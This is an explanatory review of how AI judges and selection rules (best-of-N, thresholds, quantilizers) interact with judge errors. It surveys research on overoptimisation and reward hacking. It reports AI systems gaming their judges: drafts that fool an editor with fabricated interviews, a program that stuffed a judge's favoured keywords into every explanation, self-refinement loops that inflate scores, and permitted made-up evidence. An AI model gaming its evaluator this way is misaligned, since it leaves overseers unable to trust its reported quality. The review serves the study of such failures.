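Dorner and colleagues proved that the results up to any budget are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. If the curve is known to be concave, more computation can't make the accuracy fall, so a case like Cara's is impossible. But the accuracy could still stay where it is or rise to 100%, and the early results generally aren't enough to tell which.

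They also show that the ceiling may apply to training. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for work that passes and 0 for work that fails, plus a penalty for departing from the original model. As the penalty approaches zero, the output of the best possible trained model becomes a random pick from the original model's passing work. The developer no longer has to generate and discard drafts that fail, but precision is the same as under the threshold rule.

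### Tests on maths problems

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the theory on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers, and other models from the same families judged them. Each judge reasoned through an answer and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers usually averaged five such scores, because a single score takes only a few distinct values.

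For a handful of individual questions, they collected and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve, and compared each rule's predicted accuracy with simulations. The two were very close, but the same answers supplied both the curve and the simulations, so the match confirms the formulas more than it shows an ability to forecast. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N performed almost identically with different judges up to three answers, and then the results diverged, much as with Ann, Ben and Cara. On another, the threshold rule consistently beat best-of-N even though the ROC curve wasn't perfectly concave.

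They then ran both rules on the full test sets, using Qwen3-1.7B to write the answers and two larger Qwen3 models as judges. They stopped each threshold search after 25 answers and counted it as wrong if nothing had passed. At small budgets, the threshold rule was more accurate for the same average number of answers, but best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two judges did equally well at small budgets, and the larger judge did better only at larger budgets.

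The theorem covers a single question, so it doesn't guarantee the advantage that the threshold rule showed on full test sets. Part of that advantage may come from the rule generating fewer answers for easy questions and more for hard ones, whereas best-of-N generates the same number for each. The tests also provide little evidence about very strict thresholds, because the judges gave full marks so freely that the search often ended after a few answers even with the threshold at the maximum.

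### Average precision or precision at the top

Dorner and colleagues raise the bar as the budget grows. In practice, people often keep the bar fixed, and the two rules then have different ceilings. Iyengar shows that choosing among everything above a fixed bar gives the average precision of passing work, while taking the top score gives the precision at the top of the scale. With the bar at the pass mark, Ben and Cara both have an average precision of 79%, but the top precision is 100% for Ben and zero for Cara.

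Real judges differ in the same way. Iyengar used published data with 100 answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each of 500 maths problems (MATH-500) and 646 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Eight language models had passed or rejected each answer, and a system called Weaver had scored each answer by combining the opinions of many weak judges. On MATH-500, the answer with the top Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen from those a judge had passed. On GPQA, the answer with the top Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for an answer that a single judge had passed.

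These figures compare Weaver's score with other judges' verdicts, so they don't isolate the effect of the selection rule. But they show that scores at the top of the scale can be reliable on one kind of question and not on another, even when the scoring system and the model writing the answers are the same.

A fairer comparison comes from software engineering, where Iyengar applied both rules to the scores of a single judge. An AI agent had made at least 22 attempts to fix each of 492 reported software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test, and a language model had estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With two or more attempts, taking the fix with the top score beat choosing at random among the fixes that scored above the bar, whichever bar was tested.

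This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, because Iyengar gave both rules the same number of attempts and no credit for stopping early. Once all the attempts exist, choosing at random among those that pass ignores which scored higher. If higher scores are at least as reliable as lower ones, taking the top score does at least as well as choosing at random. The threshold rule's advantage comes from stopping early and using the saved attempts on searches that need more.

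### Asking more judges

A newspaper that wants better precision could have several editors vote on each draft. Voting improves precision only if it lowers the ratio of $F$ to $T$. Iyengar tested voting by taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge chosen at random from the eight.

On MATH-500, a single verdict passed 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine verdicts passed 96% and 53%, so the ratio between the two rates hardly changed, and nor did the share of questions answered correctly. Voting helped little because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were passed by at least six of the eight judges.

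On GPQA, the majority passed a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 answers to choose from, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. With four answers, the gain was only 1.2 points, because false passes matter less when the main difficulty is finding a right answer.

### Limits on how far the output may stray

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) recommends best-of-N when the delivered work may differ a lot from what the generator usually produces, and "rejection sampling" when it must stay close. This looks like the opposite of Dorner and colleagues' conclusion, but much of the disagreement comes from terminology. The paper uses "rejection sampling" for a different method, which sometimes delivers work the judge has rejected, and calls the threshold rule *accept-if-correct*.

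They also limit how far an ideal rule can stray from the generator, because one that strays too far may require work that nobody could realistically obtain by sampling from the generator. For each delivered draft, they calculate how many times more likely the rule is to deliver it than the generator is to write it. The average of this ratio over delivered drafts must not exceed a limit, $\beta$.

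In the newspaper example, the threshold rule delivers only the 34% of drafts that pass, which makes each of them 1/0.34, or 2.9, times as likely to be delivered as before. If $\beta$ is below 2.9, the newspaper can't use this rule, however accurate it is. If $\beta$ is 2, rejection sampling would deliver a passing draft 81% of the time and a rejected one 19% of the time. About 65% of the delivered drafts would be good, from an average of 2.4 attempts. Best-of-N would also deliver good work about 65% of the time with a batch of four, the largest that stays within the limit.

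If $\beta$ is large, best-of-N can use a batch of any size, and its accuracy approaches 79%. The threshold rule reaches 79% with 2.9 drafts on average. So when there is no effective limit on distance, Mukherjee and colleagues have formulas that agree with those of Dorner and colleagues. They argue for best-of-N in that situation partly because modern chips can generate a whole batch at once. Their version of best-of-N uses a judge that only passes or rejects drafts, so the method can't benefit from a judge like Ben, whose top marks mean more than his passes.

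### Weak tests and hard tasks

Before these formulas appeared, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect of false passes in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using two popular sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few automatic tests, which they used as the judge. To measure true quality, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, later versions with many more tests per task.

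In one task, a model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its function also rounded each number down to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. Incorrect programs that passed also tended to be worse in other ways, such as ignoring instructions about naming and comments.

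Iyengar later reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found an apparently opposite trend. The original HumanEval tests passed a larger share of the wrong programs from stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it to mean the share of wrong programs that pass.

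If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 5% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and harder to catch, but it makes far fewer. Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP+, and a similar one after running about 80,000 programs from a third set of tasks, CodeContests.

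Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that pass after many failures are more likely to be wrong. Across a mixture of tasks, a long run of failures is a sign that the task is hard, and a larger share of passing work is wrong on hard tasks. For any single task, the length of the search still makes no difference to the chance that passing work is wrong.

They illustrate this with a model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With these numbers, the chance that a passing program is correct depends on when it arrives:

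| First program to pass | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1st attempt | 84% |
| 2nd attempt | 58% |
| 3rd attempt | 42% |
| 4th attempt | 38% |

Easy tasks are nearly all finished after two attempts, and the chance then settles at 37%, the precision on hard tasks.

Differences in difficulty also make repeated attempts less useful than a simple average suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average across a sample of 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. For the same reason, the newspaper's 69% for five drafts applies only to a single topic or to equally difficult topics.

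If wrong work does harm, a falling chance of success is a reason to stop even when attempts are free. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one loses $c$. Accepting a program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 1, the chance must be above 50%, so in the table above the search should end after two attempts. If $c$ is 4, the chance must be above 80%, which leaves only one attempt. If $c$ is 8, the chance must be above 89%, so it is better not to try.

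Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real programs, with 200 attempts per task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Across their experiments, the best limit was often below ten, but it was much higher for Code Llama models when errors did little harm, because their share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts. The researchers could not explain why the model families differed.

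Later work supports the ceiling on accuracy more firmly than the finding that the best limit on attempts is small. The formulas of Dorner and colleagues and of Iyengar both include the ceiling. It is usually higher for a stronger generator, because more of its work is good, but with a fixed bar, extra attempts can't take any generator past its own ceiling. Iyengar's reanalysis didn't repeat the calculation with a penalty for wrong programs, and the models that Stroebl and colleagues used are now old. More of the tasks would be easy for a stronger model, which would change the best limit. Dorner and colleagues and Iyengar also count delivering nothing as no better than delivering a mistake, so in their results allowing more attempts never makes a threshold search with a fixed bar do worse. A newspaper that would rather leave a space than print a false story should set a lower limit than those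 results suggest.

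## Which rule rewards a judge's errors more?

An editor who only passes or rejects drafts can wrongly pass a bad draft but can't rank it above the good ones, as an editor who gives scores can. Suppose 1% of the model's drafts fool the scoring editor completely, perhaps because they quote moving interviews that the model made up. These drafts are bad, but each scores higher than any honest draft.

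If 20% of drafts pass the bar honestly, one fooling draft passes for every twenty honest ones, so the newspaper prints a fooling draft about 5% of the time. If only 1% pass honestly, as many fooling drafts pass as honest ones, and the rate rises to 50%. Best-of-N prints a fooling draft whenever the batch contains one, which happens 5% of the time with five drafts and 63% of the time with a hundred.

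The strictness of a rule therefore matters as well as its type. A lenient bar and a small batch are about equally safe, and a strict bar and a large batch are both dangerous. When both rules use the same number of drafts on average, the newspaper prints a fooling draft this often:

| Average number of drafts | Threshold rule | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 18% |
| 50 | 50% | 39% |
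| 100 | 100% | 63% |

In the last row, only drafts that fool the editor pass, as with Cara's top marks. The threshold rule ends with a top-scoring draft more often than best-of-N does, and this does harm when only bad drafts get top scores.

### How much can each rule magnify a rare output?

Let $q$ be the pass rate. The threshold rule makes every passing draft $1/q$ times as likely to be delivered as it would be in a single attempt, and it never delivers a failing draft. Best-of-N makes any draft at most $N$ times as likely, because the draft must appear in the batch to be delivered, and $N$ attempts make that at most $N$ times as likely as one attempt does.

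Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact chance that best-of-N delivers a draft $y$, provided that no two different drafts have the same score:

$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores lower. Taking the best of ten drafts makes a draft at the very top about 10 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and a median one 0.02 times as likely. If one draft in ten reaches the bar, stopping at the first that does makes every draft in the top tenth 10 times as likely.

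Researchers usually measure the distance from the generator by the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average, over delivered drafts, of the logarithm of this multiplier. For the threshold rule it is $\log(1/q)$. For best-of-N it is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula, however, grows without limit as $N$ rises. It is very close for essays, because the model almost never writes the same essay twice. If no essay has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being written and $N$ is 100, the error is at most 0.00002.

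The next table compares the best of 100 with three bars. The scores follow the same exponential distribution as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Largest multiplier | KL divergence | Average judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Bar that 1 in 100 reaches | 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Bar that 1 in 66 reaches | 66 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Bar that 1 in 37 reaches | 37 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

To get the same average score as the best of 100, the newspaper needs a bar that one draft in 66 reaches. This bar magnifies a rare error by a third less than best-of-N can, but its KL divergence is larger. Which rule is safer therefore depends on the measure of distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds a family of such measures, the Rényi divergences, which run from KL up to the logarithm of the largest multiplier. For a bar,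 they all equal $\log(1/q)$. For best-of-N, the bound rises from the KL formula to $\log N$.

For a rare and very harmful output, the largest multiplier measures the risk better than KL divergence does. Suppose the generator writes a particular essay that fools the judge once in a million tries, and a system delivers that essay 10% of the time but otherwise behaves like the generator. The system's KL divergence is only about 1.06, slightly less than the limit for best-of-seven. But best-of-seven can deliver that essay at most seven times in a million.

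### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a similar idea, the *quantilizer*, as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, according to their weights.

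If the base distribution is the model's output and the utility is the editor's score, this is the threshold rule with the bar at the top-$q$ score. The two match only if the drafts are independent and the bar is set as a percentile for each topic. A fixed score of 8 could be a top-30% bar on an easy topic, with a multiplier of 3, and a top-0.1% bar on a hard one, with a multiplier of 1,000.

Taylor's guarantee covers any cost that the utility leaves out, as long as it is never negative. If $c$ is this hidden cost, then

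$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

The proof uses the fact that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. Suppose printing the model's first draft leads to an average of $2 in libel costs. With a bar at the top 10%, the average is at most $20, even if the editor knows nothing about libel and prefers libellous drafts. With a bar at the top 1%, the limit is $200.

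Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs has a higher expected utility. If no draft may become more than ten times as likely, the average score is highest when every draft in the top tenth becomes exactly ten times as likely, which uses up all the probability. Best-of-ten has the same limit but gives some probability to lower-scoring drafts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Explained simply: quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as a simpler version that is almost as good, and the table above supports this, with 5.2 against 5.6 for the same largest multiplier.

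A pure maximiser has no such limit, because it can turn a one-in-a-billion action into a certainty. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* notes that this can happen even if the maximiser is penalised for unusual actions. It may still settle on a single action, and that action could contain all the hidden harm.

According to the post, the guarantee assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If ordinary drafts also do unseen good, such as including a warning that the editor doesn't value, selection could remove it. Only copying the base distribution keeps the hidden effects as they were. If hidden harm has a known upper limit, taking the top-scoring action may give a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizing is worthwhile only if fairly common actions score much better than average. The post leaves open whether important real tasks meet these conditions.

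The base distribution also has to be safe enough. A top-1% bar can make a disastrous draft up to 100 times as likely, so if one draft in a million would be a disaster, the risk rises to at most one in 10,000. The bar guarantees nothing if one draft in a hundred would be a disaster. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the multipliers compound when choices build on each other. Ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely.

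### The winner's curse under both rules

So far the editor has misjudged only a few fooling drafts, but smaller errors also affect what the newspaper prints. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it, which is called the *winner's curse*. The more drafts the newspaper compares, the more likely the winner is one the editor has overrated. A bar has the same effect, because overrated drafts reach it more easily than underrated ones.

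Whether this leads to worse essays depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose true quality averages 7 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one case, the editor's errors follow the same kind of curve, with the same standard deviation and an average of zero. In the other, the editor scores 99% of drafts exactly right, but the remaining 1%, which are of ordinary quality on average, outrank everything else. The average true quality of the printed essay is then:

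| Average number of drafts | Bell-curve errors, bar | Bell-curve errors, best-of-N | 1% fooling drafts, bar | 1% fooling drafts, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.62 | 7.54 | 7.81 | 7.70 |
| 20 | 7.73 | 7.66 | 7.86 | 7.76 |
| 50 | 7.86 | 7.80 | 7.67 | 7.68 |
| 100 | 7.94 | 7.89 | 7.00 | 7.46 |

When the judge's errors follow a bell curve, more selection always improves quality, even though overrating grows too. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of 8.77 and an average true quality of 7.89. The threshold rule produces slightly higher quality and slightly more overrating. When some drafts fool the judge, quality peaks at around twenty drafts under either rule and then falls. It peaks higher under the threshold rule but then falls more steeply.

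The bell curve is *light-tailed*, meaning very large errors are extremely rare. Fooling drafts are a crude version of *heavy-tailed* errors, where a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from excellent work. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of quality and quality is light-tailed, raising the bar far enough brings the expected quality back to that of an ordinary draft. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence doesn't remove this problem, according to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. The limit doesn't help because making the one-in-a-million essay common takes very little divergence.

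Errors don't have to be heavy-tailed to do harm. Yano and colleagues study problems with right and wrong answers, and treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few attempts the averages decide the contest, and with many the spreads do. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

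$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those of wrong answers. Say that correct answers average one point more. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.4 points larger, $N^*$ is 23. If it is 0.3 points larger, $N^*$ is about 260, and at 0.2 points it is about 268,000. A developer who slightly misjudges the spread could be wrong about the safe number of attempts by a factor of a thousand.

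The same curves also limit how high a bar should be. Suppose half of all answers are right. Scores for right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Raising the bar from 2 to 4 then lowers the share of passing answers that are right from 67% to 39%, while the share of all answers that pass falls from about one in eight to one in 570.

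Yano and colleagues examined scores from six reward models on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers per pairing. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the highest-scoring of many answers can be wrong. The problems came from mathematics and programming, so the results don't show how common this pattern is for essays.

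### Evidence that best-of-N can go too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) made overoptimisation a standard subject of experiments. The researchers used one reward model as the gold standard, trained others to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The gold-standard score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) recounts. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

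Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They trained programs in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff to avoid, using rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a larger batch can magnify a judge's errors. Suppose the judge's average squared error on the generator's ordinary answers is $\varepsilon^2$. Best-of-N makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely, so the average squared error on the answers it delivers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of the error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.2 for a batch of four, 0.5 for a batch of 25 and 1 for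 a batch of 100. A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because no error on this scale can be larger. The same reasoning gives a limit of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$ for a bar.

They measure the result by *regret*, which here means how much worse the delivered answer is than the answers of some better method. For a large enough batch, and leaving out a constant factor, regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

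where $R$ is the highest possible reward and $C$ is larger when the generator rarely writes good answers. The first term falls as the batch grows, because a bigger batch is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because the errors have more influence. Huang and colleagues also proved that the second term isn't just caution in the mathematics. For any batch size, there are tasks on which regret really is about that large, ignoring logarithmic factors.

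Even with the ideal $N$, best-of-N can have a regret of around $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method has a regret closer to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these regrets are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

Huang and colleagues used the small language model Phi-3-Mini to answer school maths problems from GSM8K, and used a reward model to choose each answer from a batch of 8,192. With OASST, the weakest of four reward models, the chosen answers were 5.6% less accurate than Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers. With ARMO-RM, the strongest, they were 13.1% more accurate. The batch was the same size in both cases, so no single number of attempts is safe for every judge.

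### Choosing how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues suggest testing to find the best amount of selection. Their method, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive to use every time. It works out how true quality varies with the cheap judge's score, calculates the average true quality for each $N$, and finds the $N$ at which that average stops rising.

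This curve has at most one turning point if true quality, plotted against the judge's score, also has at most one. They say the same holds however true quality varies with the score, but that is too general. Suppose a draft is good only if its score is between the median and the top 10%, or in the top 0.1%. The best of three is then good 61% of the time, the best of thirty 7% and the best of a thousand 63%. When true quality turns more than once, HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point.

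HedgeTune can also adjust *soft best-of-N*, which chooses from the batch at random but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the judge's score misleading only for those it rated in the top 5%. With batches of about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the right setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In another test with trained reward models, some judges were so poor that the best setting was not to select at all.

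Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no true scores. As answers arrive, a program fits two bell curves to their scores and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to right answers. If the lower curve is wider, the program estimates $N^*$ and stops when it reaches that number, but never before 32 answers. With one reward model, this was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and needed fewer answers on the sets of problems where accuracy eventually fell, but it didn't improve accuracy on the other sets. The method also relies on right answers scoring higher on average, so it could perform badly with a judge that gives wrong answers higher scores.

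Huang and colleagues instead change how the program chooses. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, has one setting for the number of attempts and another, $\beta$, for how cautious to be:

1. It generates a batch of answers and uses their scores and $\beta$ to calculate a cutoff.
2. It goes through the answers one at a time and rejects any that score below the cutoff.
3. It accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff, and delivers the first one it accepts.

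This is a softened version of the threshold rule. No answer becomes more than about $R/\beta$ times as likely, however many attempts the program makes, so $\beta$ plays much the same role as the pass rate of a bar. For any fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues proved a limit on regret that does not depend on the batch size.

On the GSM8K problems with the weakest reward model, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% for best-of-N. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically clear, even though the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case.

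### Penalising unfamiliar work

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it limits every unusual answer, including good ones. Their alternative, *caution*, lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer is to the reward model.

They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it trained on, so the error indicates how strange an answer is. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and delivers the answer with the highest result. A newspaper could apply a bar to the same adjusted score.

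Yu and colleagues tested caution on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with batches of up to 512. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, then also tried it on harder maths problems and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any batch size, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
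| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model's scores made the results worse there.

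Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 answers. The solution didn't give its final answer in the required form, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. A penalty for strangeness is well suited to catching badly formatted answers, but it would help less against mistakes the model makes all the time, and it could count against an essay that is unusual because it is original.

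### What happens when computation gets cheaper?

If the newspaper sets its budget in money or hours, the danger of a large batch grows as drafts become cheaper or faster to produce, even if its rule, editor and model stay the same. Suppose $10 buys 20 drafts today, 200 when the price falls to a tenth, and 2,000 when it falls to a hundredth. If 1% of drafts fool the editor, the chance of printing one rises from 18% to 87% and then to almost 100%. If only 0.1% do, the chance rises from 2% to 18% and then to 86%.

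A budget in hours has the same effect when faster computers, or more of them running in parallel, produce more drafts before the deadline. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to $N$ setting both how much computation best-of-N uses and how heavily it relies on the judge.

If 20% of drafts meet the bar on merit, cheaper computation lowers the newspaper's bill, but the newspaper still needs about five drafts on average and still prints one that fooled the editor about 5% of the time. This assumes that the model and the editor stay the same, because a better model would make the same bar easier to pass. It also assumes that the drafts are independent, because a model that sees its scores in a revision loop can learn to exploit the editor's mistakes.

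A bar that no honest draft can reach gives no such protection. Only fooling drafts can pass it, so the newspaper prints one if its budget covers enough attempts to find one. With $10 to spend, it would print a fooling draft 18% of the time at today's price and 87% of the time at a tenth of that price, the same rates as with best-of-N. Otherwise, it would print nothing.

A newspaper that prefers best-of-N can keep the risk steady by fixing the number of drafts instead of the amount it spends. Five drafts will include one that fools the judge 5% of the time, however much each draft costs.

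## What happens when the worker sees its score and tries again?

Those limits hold only if the model writes each draft without seeing how the editor scored the others. Most people and many AI agents don't work that way. A writer who sees a score and comments can keep what the editor liked and change the rest, so an essay that would almost never appear by chance can become likely within a few rounds.

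Suppose an essay fools the editor completely only if it has five features, such as a charming opening and a line from a famous poet. Each feature turns up in one draft in ten, independently of the others, so one draft in 100,000 has all five. Fifty independent drafts will include such an essay about 0.05% of the time. Now suppose each feature raises the score on its own. The writer rewrites one feature at a time, checks the score after each change, and keeps whatever raises it. Each feature takes ten tries on average, and the writer has all five within fifty tries 57% of the time. Compared with writing a single draft, best-of-50 can make an essay at most 50 times as likely, while fifty rounds of feedback make this one about 57,000 times as likely.

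The same process also finds real improvements. If the five features were accurate figures, a clear argument and the like, the writer would reach a good essay far sooner by revising than by starting again each time. Feedback helps the writer raise the score faster, and whether that is good depends on how closely the score follows quality.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes between selecting from a fixed generator's output and adapting the generator to a fixed judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case of adaptation in which a program repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that looked for defects, while a judge checked the model's explanations. The program detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, and instructed the model to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations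 that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in reporting defects didn't change.

### Application essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with human scores over five rounds of revision. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One language model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the author used them to rewrite the essay. This produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

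The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now old. They also recruited 23 people who had humanities degrees or taught humanities. Each version received scores from three of them, who used the same marking scheme as the judge, and nobody saw more than one version from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off much higher, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the marking scheme where both scores kept rising. On the other parts, such as depth and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in later rounds. With GPT-4, the judge also gave higher scores than people, but the human scores were rising in the later rounds.

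Pan and colleagues had the model score each version again without the earlier conversation, to test whether it generally scored too high. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the revision process.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when author and judge both saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of information can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs saw more rounds in total than the pairs that saw one each. They suspect that an author and judge with the same history misread the marking scheme in the same way. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

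One published example is an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author reworded the opening and added two closing sentences about how the experience had shaped their leadership. The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned what appears to be the same essay, and the judge cut the detail score from 9 to 7.

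### Do newer models do the same?

More recent experiments use much stronger models but mostly measure success by other models' scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote projects consisting of code and a short paper, and the same seven graded them, in every combination of writer and grader. The average score rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds.

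Part of the gain came from extra working time. When the six models other than the writer marked the final versions, they gave 73% to projects revised with feedback and 65% to projects revised without it. Excluding Haiku 4.5, a weaker model that feedback helped unusually much, the figures were 78% and 74%. For Opus 5.5, the best writer, they were 94% and 93%. The six usually included the grader that had supplied the feedback, so this check isn't fully independent.

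The marks were also noisy. When a grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the third round were smaller than the grader's own variation. A project could score well despite serious errors. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only one of them, the use of simulated data, lowered the score substantially.

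Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured the noise directly. They used one model, Qwen3.6-35B, to review and edit 984 scientific papers over ten rounds. As a comparison, they had it review the unedited papers repeatedly:

| Edits | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Any, including made-up evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

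Without the first row, cosmetic editing would look much more effective than it was. Letting the model invent evidence didn't help further. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards limited the fabrication, or that the edits made the papers inconsistent and the reviewer marked them down for it.

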